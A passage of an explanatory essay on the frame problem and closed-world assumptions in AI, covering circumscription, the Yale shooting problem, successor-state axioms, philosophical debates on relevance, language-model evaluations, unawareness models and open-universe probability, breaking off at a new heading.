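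In the river puzzle, a program could conjecture that the only objects are those that follow from the puzzle and from common knowledge. This rules out the bridge and the helicopter, but it seems to rule out the oars as well, because the puzzle does not mention them. McCarthy's answer was to treat obstacles as objects too. Common knowledge then includes the rule that a boat can cross a river unless something, such as a leak or a lack of oars, prevents it. The program circumscribes the predicate "prevents", finds that the facts do not require any obstacle to exist, and concludes that there isn't one.

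He used the same device for moving blocks. One axiom states that block x will be on block y after a move unless something prevents it. Further axioms list things that prevent a move: x or y is not a block, something is already on top of one of them, or x is too heavy. Under circumscription, these are the only obstacles. A programmer who later learns that glue can hold a block down adds an axiom about glue and leaves the others unchanged.

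McCarthy later called this quality *elaboration tolerance*, meaning how easily people can extend a description to cover new circumstances. Amarel's three digits have very little of it. They can't represent a bridge or a leak, so adding either one to the puzzle would require a new representation. With circumscription, adding "There is a bridge a mile upstream" is enough to withdraw the conclusion that there is no bridge.

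### Inference in puzzles, conjecture in life

McCarthy remarked that circumscription seems to be "a rule of inference" in puzzles but "a rule of conjecture" in life. The formula is the same in both, but the justification for using it differs. By convention, a puzzle contains only what its text and common knowledge imply. A solver can therefore correctly infer that there is no bridge, and anyone who insists on one has misunderstood the exercise. A university's enrollment list is similar, because being on the list is part of what makes someone enrolled.

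If six people really came to a riverbank and asked for help, the river would not have to match their description. McCarthy wrote that one would then treat the result of circumscription as a hypothesis. McCarthy's *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, another part of the paper, spells out what the hypothesis is: that the program's facts include all the relevant ones. A program might act on this at once, or it might be more cautious and look for further facts that would change the plan. (McCarthy doubted that probabilities could replace the conjecture, since people usually settle on the normal case before they think of any alternatives.)

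Looking for more facts can reveal a leak if the program has "leak" on its list of obstacles, but it helps much less with an obstacle that nobody has listed, because the program does not know what to look for. Treating obstacles as things still lets the program act on a vague warning. If a ferryman says that something is wrong with the boat but will not say what, the program can represent the warning as "there is something that prevents crossing" and drop its plan. A new obstacle is then a novel category, because the program has a slot for it, whereas MYCIN had no slot for the cholera patient's death. But the program assumes by default that no obstacle exists, so it will set out across the river unless someone warns it.

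The slot also covers only things that make an action fail. Nothing prevents a boat trip that succeeds but exposes the passengers to a disease, so circumscribing "prevents" would not make the program account for the disease.

### The gun that becomes unloaded

McCarthy hoped that circumscription would solve the frame problem as well. In 1984 he introduced a predicate Ab, for "abnormal", and a law of inertia under which every property persists unless something abnormal happens to it. For a property f, an event e and a situation s, the law is:

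Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, e, s) → Holds(f, result(e, s))

The program then circumscribes Ab, so that as few abnormal things happen as the facts allow. According to Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, McCarthy applied this to blocks that a robot could move and paint. He expected that in every minimal model, meaning one without unnecessary abnormality, moving a block would leave all the colors the same. He was wrong, and two researchers at Yale University found a much simpler example of the problem.

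Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, described a person, whom later writers call Fred, and a gun. Someone loads the gun, waits for a while and shoots at Fred. There are four axioms:

1. Fred is alive at the start.
2. After a loading, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded when someone shoots, Fred is dead afterwards, and the shooting is abnormal with respect to his being alive.
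4. Every property persists unless an event is abnormal with respect to it.

No axiom mentions any effect of waiting, so the gun should stay loaded and Fred should die. But there are two minimal models:

| Situation | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Fred alive | Fred alive |
| After loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun not loaded |
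| After shooting | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| Only abnormality | Shooting ends Fred's life | Waiting unloads the gun |

In the unintended model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait for no reason. This breaks none of the axioms, because axiom 4 lets a property change if the change counts as abnormal, and axiom 3 does not apply to a gun that isn't loaded.

Every model must have at least one abnormality. Without one, Fred would stay alive and the gun would stay loaded until the shot, and axiom 3 would then make the shot abnormal. These two models have exactly one abnormality each, so both are minimal. Counting the abnormalities would not separate them either.

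A program may conclude only what is true in all the minimal models. It can therefore prove that Fred is alive until the shot, but it can prove only weak statements about what follows, such as "Fred is alive or dead". These statements are true but useless for planning. Hanks and McDermott obtained the same result when they replaced circumscription with Reiter's default logic or McDermott's own nonmonotonic logic. A revised version of their paper appeared the next year as *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987).

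They traced the difference between the models to the order in which events are considered. People start with the loading and reason forward, assuming at each step that nothing abnormal happens, which leads to the intended model. A program that starts from the end and assumes that the shooting was normal has to conclude that the gun was not loaded, and therefore that the wait was abnormal. Yoav Shoham proposed choosing the "chronologically minimal" model, in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. This gives the right answer for Fred, but it does not work in general. If someone loads a gun, waits three times and then finds it unloaded, Shoham's preference places the unloading in the third wait, though nothing favors the third wait over the first.

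Logicians could write more complex versions of circumscription that gave priority to normality at earlier times, and Lifschitz had already done so. But Hanks and McDermott concluded that the logic would not explain why the answer was right, because logicians would be choosing the axiom to fit an answer they had already justified on other grounds.

Readers who are sure that Fred dies are partly relying on the storyteller to have left nothing out, as they would with a puzzle. Tenenberg (1990), in *Abandoning the Completeness Assumptions*, notes that readers expect a storyteller to mention it if somebody unloads the gun. Hanks and McDermott conceded that if several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume the gun was no longer loaded.

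### One axiom for each property

Several researchers then tried listing the actions that can change each property, instead of the properties each action leaves alone. This approach does not minimize anything. For the painted object, the axiom would be "if an object's color has changed, someone has painted it". Schubert's *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* (1990) showed how these *explanation closure* axioms could replace frame axioms in ordinary logic.

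Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, combined the effects of actions and these explanations into a single *successor-state axiom* for each property. A property holds after an action if and only if the action causes it, or it held before and the action does not end it. In symbols, let do(a, s) be the situation that results from doing action a in situation s:

F(x, do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(x, a, s) ∨ (F(x, s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(x, a, s))

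Here γ⁺ stands for all the listed ways an action can make F true, and γ⁻ for all the listed ways an action can make F false. As in Clark's completion, the "if and only if" makes the list of causes complete.

The axiom for color is:

Color(x, c, do(a, s)) ↔ a = paint(x, c) ∨ (Color(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃c′(a = paint(x, c′) ∧ c′ ≠ c))

An object has color c after an action if the action painted it c, or if it already had color c and the action did not paint it another color. Suppose A is red and someone paints it blue. A is now blue, and it is no longer red because the action painted it another color. If someone then moves A to the garden, A stays blue because it was already blue and moving it did not paint it another color. A similar axiom for position implies that A is now in the garden.

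The same method applies to Fred. If unloading is the only listed action that makes a loaded gun unloaded, then waiting leaves the gun loaded and the shot kills Fred. (The program also needs unique names for actions, so that "wait" cannot be another name for "unload".) The axiom for the gun rules out the unintended model.

The planner with 100 actions and 500 properties needs 500 successor-state axioms instead of 49,500 frame axioms. It also needs 100 axioms stating when each action is possible. Each successor-state axiom mentions only the actions that affect its property, so most are short.

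Indirect effects are harder to handle. McIlraith found a way to compile them into successor-state axioms, though only for theories of a restricted form. Lifschitz describes another method, Reiter's "frame default" of 1980, which lets a program assume that a property persists whenever this is consistent with everything else it can derive. Lifschitz argues that the frame default lost its reputation unfairly; Hanks and McDermott had tested a different rule, a default about abnormality. By 2001, programmers had used the frame default in a system that checked whether astronauts could still maneuver the Space Shuttle after several parts of its control system had failed. Flipping a switch directly changes only the switch's position, and the program derived the indirect effects from rules about the equipment.

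### A pot of paint

Suppose someone moves the blue object into a pot of green paint. The axiom for color lists only painting, not moving, so the program proves that the object is still blue and not green.

This is worse than lacking frame axioms, because a program with only the two effect rules cannot derive the object's color, while a program with the successor-state axiom proves the wrong color. If a camera then detects that the object is green, the program's facts contradict each other, and in ordinary logic every sentence follows from a contradiction.

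A programmer can repair the axiom by adding a second cause. Let Dyes(a, x, c) mean that action a is either painting x with color c or moving x into a pot of paint of color c. The new axiom is:

Color(x, c, do(a, s)) ↔ Dyes(a, x, c) ∨ (Color(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃c′(Dyes(a, x, c′) ∧ c′ ≠ c))

This gives the right answer for the pot, but the programmer had to replace the old axiom. Adding a sentence would not have been enough, because the old axiom excludes every cause it does not list. In practice, a program can generate successor-state axioms from a list of effects, so the programmer only has to add the new effect and run the program again. The new version of the theory may then drop a conclusion that the old version supported, but the reasoning within each version remains monotonic.

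The repair also depends on what the program's language can express. If the language has a predicate for pots of paint, someone forgot to include a cause. If it doesn't, the program represents the pot as just another position, and someone has to extend the ontology before anyone can state the exception. The program cannot distinguish these cases, because in both it has the same proof that the object is blue.

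### Economical representation, complete causes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved". This is fair for the question McCarthy and Hayes asked, which was how to write down the effects of actions without writing down all the non-effects. Several methods now do this, but all of them need someone to supply the relevant causes. De Giacomo and Levesque, in *Progression and Regression Using Sensors*, call this a "strong completeness assumption": once a programmer has specified the direct and indirect effects of the given actions, a property changes only in one of those ways. Reiter calls his method "a simple solution (sometimes)" in the full title of his paper, and Schubert's subtitle restricts his to "worlds with fully specified actions".

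Tenenberg divides the assumption into three parts: all change comes from an agent's actions, the planner knows about every action, and it knows all the consequences of each one. The pot of paint violates the third. The other two fail whenever anyone else is around. Tenenberg explains that people who write frame axioms usually mean that an action does not *affect* a property, for example that carrying an object does not change its color, but they write that the property does not *change* while the action takes place. If a child paints the object while the robot is carrying it, the intended claim is still true but the written one is false. The standard notation makes this mismatch hard to avoid. Brachman and Levesque list among its limitations that it has no hidden actions by outsiders and no simultaneous actions.

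Assuming that facts persist can lead to errors even if nobody interferes. A planner that has a record of its car battery being charged, and no record of an event that would discharge it, will still treat the battery as charged ten years later. Tenenberg argues that confidence in a belief should fade as the information gets older, and proposes using statistics about how often things stay the same.

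Without the completeness assumption, a planner can avoid false conclusions, but it can conclude very little. Schubert gave the example of money in a pocket. Given the axiom that money disappears only when its owner spends it, an agent that has bought nothing can prove that it still has its money. But money can also be lost or stolen, so the axiom is false. Adding loss and theft to the list of causes makes the axiom true, but the agent can rarely prove that neither has happened, so it can no longer prove that it has any money.

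De Giacomo and Levesque offer a compromise, in which the program uses a successor-state axiom only under stated conditions and otherwise relies on sensors. A robot may assume that a door stays as it left it if the robot is alone in the building. If other people are there, it has to go and look. They note that this is useful for a security robot, which can infer that it is not alone if it closes a door and later finds it open. But this inference depends on having a complete list of things that open doors. If a draft blew the door open and nobody had listed drafts, the robot would report an intruder.

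## Does the frame problem apply to every reasoner, or only to programs written in logic?

Even a planner with a complete list of causes has to find the few facts in its memory that matter to what it is doing. In the 1980s, philosophers extended the name "frame problem" to this wider difficulty and disagreed about whether every reasoner faces it. Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, argued that every reasoner does. Hubert Dreyfus thought AI researchers had created the problem by building programs out of explicit facts and rules. Large language models, which have no list of axioms, now provide some evidence on the question.

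### Which facts to check again

When the robot takes a teacup out of the cupboard, the spoon in the cup moves too, so the robot has to update the spoon's location as well as the cup's. Its database also contains the room temperature, the date, the color of the teapot and many other facts. How can it find the fact about the spoon without going through all the others?

A simple robot can check its facts one by one, and a modern computer could check a million quickly. But some consequences follow only from several facts together, and a million facts form about 500 billion pairs. Drew McDermott, who helped devise the example of Fred and the gun, described how most symbolic programs avoid this work: they change the facts that an action directly affects and leave the rest unchanged. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the robot example, the robot updates its facts about the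 cup and the cupboard but ignores the spoon, because its goal doesn't involve one.

Updating this way takes little computation, but it leaves the robot with a false belief about where the spoon is. That mistake does little harm with a spoon, but it could do a lot with a more dangerous object.

### The battery and the bomb

Dennett tells a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. It pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had this fact in memory but did not infer that moving the wagon would also move the bomb. The second robot, R1D1, deduces the consequences of its plan before acting. When the bomb goes off, it has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the color of the walls. The third, R2D1, sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones, and is still listing those it should ignore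 when its bomb explodes.

R1 ignored a side effect that mattered. A rule that things on a wagon move with the wagon would have saved it, but Dennett warns that such patches tend to create new problems, and that nobody can say in advance how many it would take. R2D1's failure is harder to patch. Ordinary logic is monotonic, so axioms about relevance would leave all the useless conclusions in place. They would also add what the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, whom Dennett cites, called "annoying statements about their irrelevancy". A robot needs to ignore most of what it knows without examining it first.

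Dennett called the frame problem "a new, deep epistemological problem" and said philosophers had missed it because they described ideas by their meanings and assumed the ideas would behave accordingly. David Hume, for example, could say that a child spanked for taking cookies comes to connect cookies with pain, and so leaves them alone. This does not explain why the idea of pain makes her hold back instead of reciting a poem, and anyone building such a child would have to supply the mechanism that produces the right response.

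People also need a mechanism for picking out relevant knowledge. If you carry a turkey sandwich to your chair on a plate, you rely on the turkey moving with the plate, though you don't think about it. You would be surprised to find your beer glass glued to the shelf, so in some sense you expected it to lift off. Your brain must have used that information somehow, and it had no time to run through everything you know.

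Some philosophers replied that the frame problem is just the problem of induction, which is how to justify expectations about the future. Dennett answered by imagining that R1D1 had perfect knowledge of probabilities. It would know that the wagon's wheels will make an audible noise with probability 0.7864 and that the bomb will stay on the moving wagon with probability 0.997, but it would still have to find the second number in time. "A walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff", he wrote, unless its design lets it find the right knowledge when it needs it. This seems right, so better knowledge alone would not solve the problem.

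### When to stop thinking

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, argued that no one can set limits in advance on what might be relevant. Evidence for a scientific theory can come from any field, and he thought the same was true of everyday beliefs and the consequences of actions. If so, no programmer can write a rule that confines the search to the right facts. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", and saw it as a fundamental barrier to explaining this kind of thought as computation.

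Fodor asks how a system could work out what is relevant, and a large memory is not the obstacle. A search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" among billions of pages in a fraction of a second, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but a person has already chosen those two words as the relevant ones.

Fodor credits people with using all the relevant evidence, but Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, reply that people only ever use some of it, because thinking takes effort as well as bringing benefits. For example, you might decide to cook osso buco, a veal dish, for your grandmother because she likes Italian food and praises a restaurant that specializes in it, but forget that she once said nobody could find good veal any more.

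On this account, a mind starts with whatever is easiest to notice and recall. It puts more effort into lines of thought that produce new conclusions and drops the others. Evolution and learning make this method work better than chance. For example, people notice sudden noises more than constant ones, and seeing a snake brings to mind what they know about snakes.

Fodor objected that pointing to human limits does not explain where a reasoner should stop looking for relevant facts. Sperber and Wilson answer that it should seek the most effect for the least effort, but this relies on what has usually mattered in the past. Such a reasoner will usually do well, but it is most likely to miss a fact that has rarely mattered before. That is acceptable for someone planning dinner, but more of a problem for an engineer who has to vouch for a system, because a good average record is weak evidence of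 how the system will handle a rare case.

### Fridgeons

The sleeping-dog strategy assumes that most things stay the same when something happens. Fodor attacked this assumption with an invented property: a particle is a *fridgeon* exactly when Fodor's fridge is on. When he switches it off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon, so a trivial action changes an enormous number of facts.

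The example resembles Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. Goodman defined "grue" so that it applies to green things before a certain time and to blue things after it. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". Goodman showed that induction works only with the right predicates, and Fodor made the same point about inertia.

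Logic can handle fridgeons with one axiom that covers all the particles, but it cannot justify leaving them out. Sperber and Wilson suggest a practical reason for doing so, which is that nothing further follows from knowing that a particle is a fridgeon, whereas knowing that food is refrigerated lets you infer that it will keep longer. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, adds that the point doesn't depend on strange properties. The location of an elementary particle changes even more often than whether it is a fridgeon, and we ignore it because it has no bearing on what we do. Gryz concludes that Fodor's puzzle reduces to Dennett's problem of relevance.

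The choice of predicates comes before the choice of facts. Suppose a programmer has a robot store each object's distance from itself. Every step the robot takes then changes nearly every fact in its database. If it stores positions on a map instead, a step changes only the robot's own position. The programmer makes this choice before the robot does any reasoning, and the robot cannot find a relevant fact that its predicates cannot express.

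### A regress of contexts

Relevance also depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, whereas if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now clear. A programmer could write down what is relevant in each context, but the robot would then have to recognize which context it was in.

Minsky proposed storing knowledge in "frames", stereotypes of familiar situations (the name's overlap with the frame problem is a coincidence). Dreyfus objected that this leads to "a regress of frames for recognizing relevant frames for recognizing relevant facts". In Gryz's example, a viewer must already have recognized a face to see two dots in a picture as eyes.

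The regress is a serious objection to a program that needs a rule for every step, but it has less force against a system that can take some steps without one. McCarthy (1985), in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, discusses a similar regress, in which a tortoise keeps asking Achilles to justify his use of a rule of logic. McCarthy thought Achilles should have said that he uses the rule because he is built that way. A system could likewise respond to a context without first looking up how to recognize it.

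Dreyfus would have agreed that people do something like this, since he held that everyday skill does not consist of consulting facts. He thought the frame problem came from the wrong model of intelligence and would go away with a better one. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the problem more broadly, as explaining how any "non-magical" system acts in ways that are sensitive to relevance, which includes brains. A brain may have a good solution, but that solution still has to be explained, and it is imperfect. As Dennett observed, people who plan carefully how to move a piano still run into obstacles they could have foreseen.

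### A quarrel partly about a name

Many AI researchers resented philosophers' use of their term. Patrick Hayes, who named the problem with McCarthy, wrote that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". McCarthy objected more mildly. He wanted to keep the name for the narrow problem, which he considered essentially solved, and liked McDermott's term "prediction problem" for the wider one, but he agreed with almost all the rest of Dennett's paper.

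Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls the philosophers' objections "merely superficially related" to the original problem, but says we must answer them to understand human thought as computation. Murray Shanahan judges in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the technical problem is more or less solved, but this leaves open the wider problem the philosophers raised. Gryz doubted that even the technical problem was solved, and asked where the thinking machines were that it had kept people from building. Machines with broad abilities have since been built by training on huge amounts of data, so their success does little to show that the logical solutions work.

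### What language models change

A language model learns from vast amounts of text which words tend to follow which others, and in the process learns a lot about which facts bear on which situations. It has no database of sentences to go through after each action. This weakens Fodor's conclusion, because a language model is a computational process that draws on very diverse knowledge. Dreyfus's complaint about explicit rules is easier to reconcile with language models, since nobody writes the rules of relevance for them.

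In a 2024 talk, Dietterich explains how such training widens the world a system can represent. A narrow image classifier learns only the features it needs to tell its own categories apart, while a foundation model, trained on very broad data, learns features for much of the known world. His example is a self-driving car that meets a Onewheel, an electric board with a single wheel. Even if the foundation model's training data included no Onewheels, the model should have the features to represent one and distinguish it from familiar objects. Dietterich also expects a wider context to improve a system's awareness of its situation. His caution that learned knowledge may be unreliable applies to relevance as well, since a model can have a fact and fail to use it, as R1 did.

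### A route to the library

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested this kind of selection directly. The prompt describes a city guide whose client wants to go to the library, and lists ten facts about the city, including that a car has broken down on the street, an apartment building could collapse at any moment, trains are running late, and mimosa is in bloom in a park. The model has to decide which facts affect the route. The prompt then adds that the path near an old café is closed and that the client also wants to take a train to a museum. This makes the café and the late trains relevant, though they hardly mattered before.

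Oka ran 13 models or model versions five times each and scored the answers out of ten on each of six criteria, such as selecting relevant information and adapting to changes, for a maximum of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The best small open model, Phi-3, averaged 28.0, and Phi-1 scored zero every time.

The large gap shows that the stronger models were much better at the task, but the exact scores deserve little weight. GPT-4o was the only judge and was also one of the models tested. Some of the lowest scores came from models that gave no answer at all, so those scores don't specifically measure the ability to judge relevance. The prompt also leaves the models little of the selecting, because it reduces a whole city to ten facts, few enough for R2D1 to have sorted in time, and states that some of them are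 irrelevant.

### Blocks, trucks and answer keys

In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) studied the skill of keeping track of what actions change. They used three sets of test questions about simple worlds of objects such as blocks, trucks and crates. In their method, a language model extracts the starting state and the list of actions, updates the state of every object after each action, and then compares the final state with the question. They tested it with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.

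On the easiest set, which has at most five actions per question, all three models reached 100% with this method. Given only the questions, GPT-4o scored between 89% and 97%, depending on the type of question. On another set, with up to 19 actions, the method raised GPT-4o's accuracy at tracking the world's state from 74% to 95% in a world of trucks and crates. It lowered that accuracy from 80% to 53% in a world whose starting description lists every connection between locations. Wu and Liu suspect that the long description made it hard for the model to pick out the relevant information.

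They sorted the typical errors under the three classic problems but did not count them:

- *Frame*: the model changed the state of an object that the action had not touched, or failed to change one that it had.
- *Ramification*: after moving a block off another block, the model did not register that the lower block was now clear.
- *Qualification*: the model overlooked that an action's conditions were met, or invented extra conditions and declared a possible action impossible. GPT-4o-mini did the latter especially often.

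These models made frame-type errors without using any frame axioms, which supports Dennett's view that the difficulty is not specific to logic. The scores are a poor guide to how often the best current systems make such errors, because the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier and much stronger ones have appeared since.

Better scores would still leave open what such tests can measure. Each question has one correct answer because its author has listed all the conditions and effects that count. A model that objects that someone may have glued the block to the table gets the question wrong, though in a real workshop that objection might be the most useful response. Listing every condition removes the qualification problem from the test. The answer key can also be wrong even under the test's own assumptions. Wu and Liu found several mislabeled answers in one of the three sets and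 corrected them, but could not check every question.

### Telling a system something new

A fixed answer key can therefore show how well a model selects among things somebody has already represented. Models have improved greatly at this, but it is a different task from representing something nobody has represented before.

Language models have an advantage here too, because people can give them a new concept in a sentence. A user can define "fridgeon" and ask which particles are fridgeons. This is far easier than adding death to MYCIN would have been. McCarthy thought it important to distinguish redesigning a robot from telling it relevant facts, since "a mere informant need not understand much about how the informee works", though the informant must still have noticed the fact.

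A model can also combine familiar words into possibilities that no one has written about, but there are endlessly many of these, and most are as useless as fridgeons. In 1976, an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease led to the discovery of *Legionella*. A language model trained on everything published before then could have produced a sentence about an unknown bacterium spreading from the cooling towers of air-conditioning systems, but little in its training text would have singled out that sentence as the one to investigate.

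## Can probability cover possibilities that nobody has thought of?

A program could give a small probability to a leak in the boat, a bridge, or a sea monster, instead of assuming that none exists. McCarthy considered this idea in *Missionaries and Cannibals* and rejected it. One of his reasons was that nobody can say how probable the puzzle's whole situation is, so it is hard to take seriously the probability of a bridge given that situation. His main reason was that people settle on the normal reading, with no bridge and no monster, before either possibility occurs to them. Usually, he wrote, "we don't even introduce the sample space" that contains them.

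A *sample space* is the set of all outcomes that a probability model allows. Probability theory has rules for assigning and revising probabilities once someone has chosen this set, but not for choosing it.

### Outcomes that sum to one

Meaningness' *The probability of green cheese* tries to assign a probability to every outcome of a rowboat crossing. The chance of getting across might be 0.9, of a missing oar 0.01 and of a broken arm 0.001, but electric eels, an Ebola epidemic and an invasion from space are also possible. The list has to end somewhere because the probabilities of all the outcomes must add up to one.

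Suppose a planner allows three outcomes: a safe crossing (0.97), a leak (0.02) and a missing oar (0.01). These probabilities add up to 1, and the model assigns none, not even a low one, to a sea monster. If someone adds the monster later, its probability has to come from the other three outcomes, and the rules of probability do not determine how large it should be. Listing the monster from the start with a probability of zero would not help. Bayes' rule revises a probability by multiplying it by a measure of how well the outcome predicts the evidence, so the monster's probability would stay at zero whatever the evidence.

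The planner is therefore assuming domain closure, and its probabilities describe only known unknowns, such as whether the boat leaks.

### "Something else"

An obvious fix is to add one more outcome, "something else", which philosophers of science call the *catch-all hypothesis*. This makes the list complete by definition, and a cautious person can give it a substantial probability, but it is hard to say how that probability should change when new evidence arrives.

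Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has disease A with probability 0.60, disease B with probability 0.35 and something else with probability 0.05. A laboratory test gives a result that occurs in one in 1,000 patients with A and two in 1,000 with B. To update, the doctor multiplies each disease's probability by the probability of the result given that disease, which gives 0.0006 for A and 0.0007 for B. For "something else", the doctor needs to know how often the result occurs in patients with other diseases. That figure is an average over all those diseases, weighted by how common they are, and the doctor does not have a list of them.

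The answer depends almost entirely on this missing figure. If one in ten such patients would have the result, the probability of "something else" rises from 5% to 79%. If only one in 10,000 would, it falls to 0.4%. The doctor can still compare A with B, because the ratio of their probabilities stays at six to seven whatever the missing figure is, but cannot tell from the evidence whether either is right.

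It is often sensible to suspect something else when a result is improbable under both A and B, but improbability alone is not enough. Any particular sequence of 20 fair coin flips has a probability of about one in a million, and seeing one is no reason to suspect the coin. The result counts against the known diseases only if some alternative makes it more probable, and a catch-all hypothesis does not specify how probable any result is.

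The catch-all also covers only new categories. Adding "some other organism" to MYCIN's list would have covered *Legionella*, but not the cholera patient's death.

### A proof about not knowing what you don't know

Economists faced a related problem in modeling people who fail to foresee something, such as a buyer who orders a house without realizing that city regulations will forbid the driveway. They usually use a state space, a set of complete descriptions of how the world might be. An *event* is a set of states, and an agent *knows* an event if it holds in every state the agent considers possible. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* that such models cannot represent a person who is unaware of some things but not others.

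A story about Sherlock Holmes and Watson has three possible states. If a man breaks in, the dog barks. If a dog gets in, the cat howls. If nobody intrudes, the night is silent. Watson understands a bark or a howl but infers nothing from silence, so on a silent night he considers all three states possible. He does not know that a man has broken in. He also does not know that he lacks this knowledge, because he has not ruled out the state in which the dog barks and he has it. He therefore seems to be unaware of the possibility of a human intruder.

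This definition fails when applied to Watson's awareness of his own unawareness. It makes Watson unaware of the human intruder only on silent nights, so the model treats "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" and "nobody has intruded" as the same event. Watson is aware of the possibility that nobody has intruded, so he must also be aware of exactly which possibility he is unaware of, which is absurd.

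Dekel and colleagues put three requirements on unawareness to exclude such cases:

- *Plausibility*: an agent who is unaware of an event does not know that it has happened, and does not know that he doesn't know.
- *KU introspection*: an agent never knows that he is unaware of a particular event.
- *AU introspection*: an agent who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

The proof takes only a few steps:

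1. Suppose that an agent is unaware of an event E.
2. By AU introspection, he is unaware of being unaware of E.
3. By plausibility, he does not know that he doesn't know that he is unaware of E.
4. By KU introspection, "he doesn't know that he is unaware of E" is true in every state. So there is something true in every state that he does not know.
5. In the usual models, an agent knows everything that is true in every state. This contradicts step 4, so he cannot be unaware of E.

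Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, objects to step 5. An unaware agent necessarily breaks the rule that an agent knows everything true in every state, so the rule cannot be used as evidence against the model. Rathke proposes a revised rule. Dekel and colleagues also proved a second theorem using a weaker rule, under which an agent who is aware of something knows at least the obvious truths about it, such as "if the dog barks, the dog barks". Under this weaker rule, an agent who is unaware of even one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

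They trace the result to the assumptions that every sentence is either true or false in every state and that an agent's knowledge of a sentence depends only on the states in which the sentence is true. The same states therefore describe the world both as the economist sees it and as the agent sees it. But an agent who has never thought of glue should not be considering states that specify whether the block is glued down.

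### Models with room for the unaware

In 1988, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern had already published a logic that avoids the second assumption. For each state, it lists the sentences the agent is aware of. The agent explicitly knows a sentence only if it is on the list and is true in every state he considers possible. "The block is glued down or it isn't" is true in every state, but someone who has never thought of glue does not explicitly know it.

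*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) uses several state spaces with different vocabularies. For MYCIN, a poorer space would describe only which bacteria the patient has, and a richer one would add whether the patient survives. The real state is in the richer space, but all the states MYCIN treats as possible are in the poorer one, where "the patient dies" is neither true nor false. The model can also represent several people who are unaware of different things.

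Other researchers deny that the original theorem rules out ordinary state spaces. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, point out that the proof needs the three requirements to hold in every state, including states included only to describe what the agent considers possible. If the requirements have to hold only in states that represent real situations, a three-state model can allow unawareness.

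Fritz and Lederman then prove a different impossibility result, whose assumptions need to hold only in real states. It assumes that anyone aware of "P and Q" is aware of both P and Q, and that anyone aware of "not P" is aware of P. An ordinary state space treats P as the same event as "P and a tautology", so someone aware of P is also aware of the tautology. The tautology is the negation of a contradiction, so that person is aware of the contradiction too. The contradiction is the same event as "the contradiction and Q", for any Q, so the person is also aware of Q. Fritz and Lederman conclude that ordinary state spaces may still suit some kinds of awareness, because "aware" can mean attending to something, being able to conceive of it, or being able to process it, and the assumption about "and" does not hold for all of these.

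The difference between attending to a possibility and conceiving of it also matters for programs. Better attention would not have helped MYCIN, but it would have helped Dennett's robot R1, which already had the fact about the bomb in memory.

These models let an economist reason consistently about somebody else's blind spots, for example when one party to a contract has foreseen something the other has not. They are much less useful for finding one's own, because whoever writes the richer vocabulary must already have thought of what the agent is missing. Dekel and colleagues accept that Watson may know that there is something he is unaware of, but this general suspicion is just another form of the catch-all.

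### An unknown number of balls

Some probability models relax part of the closed-world assumption. Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2005) introduced BLOG, a language for models in which the number of objects is unknown. According to *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013), BLOG lets models drop both the domain closure and unique names assumptions.

The standard example in *Introduction to BLOG Syntax* is an urn with an unknown number of balls, each blue or green. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, looks at its color and puts it back. The problem is to work out how many balls there are and whether the same ball came up twice.

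In a simpler version, suppose the urn is equally likely to hold one ball or two, each ball is equally likely to be blue or green, and nobody misjudges a color. Three draws all give blue. If there is one ball, the probability of this result is 1/2. If there are two, the result is certain when both are blue (probability 1/4) and has a 1/8 chance when only one is (probability 1/2), for a total of 5/16. The draws therefore raise the probability that there is only one ball from 50% to about 62%, so the program can update its estimate of how many objects exist without having a name for any of them.

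This improves on a fixed list of individuals. *BLOG*, a set of lecture slides by Ferris, also gives the example of radar tracking, where the number of aircraft is unknown and a program that treated its list of them as complete would be dangerous. But the programmer still declares the types of object at the start. Li and Russell (2014), in a manual for the BLOG language, define the possible worlds as those that the program's vocabulary can describe. If there is a mouse in the urn and the program has no type for mice, no possible world contains it. If the radar picks up a weather balloon, a program whose only types are aircraft and false signals has to classify it as one of those.

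Logical versions have the same limit. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) adds a few generic names to the list of named objects, enough to match the deepest nesting of "for all" and "there exists" in the program's formulas. Without them, the method reduces to domain closure. They stand for unknown individuals, but these individuals have only the properties and relations the program already uses.

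### Counting what has turned up once

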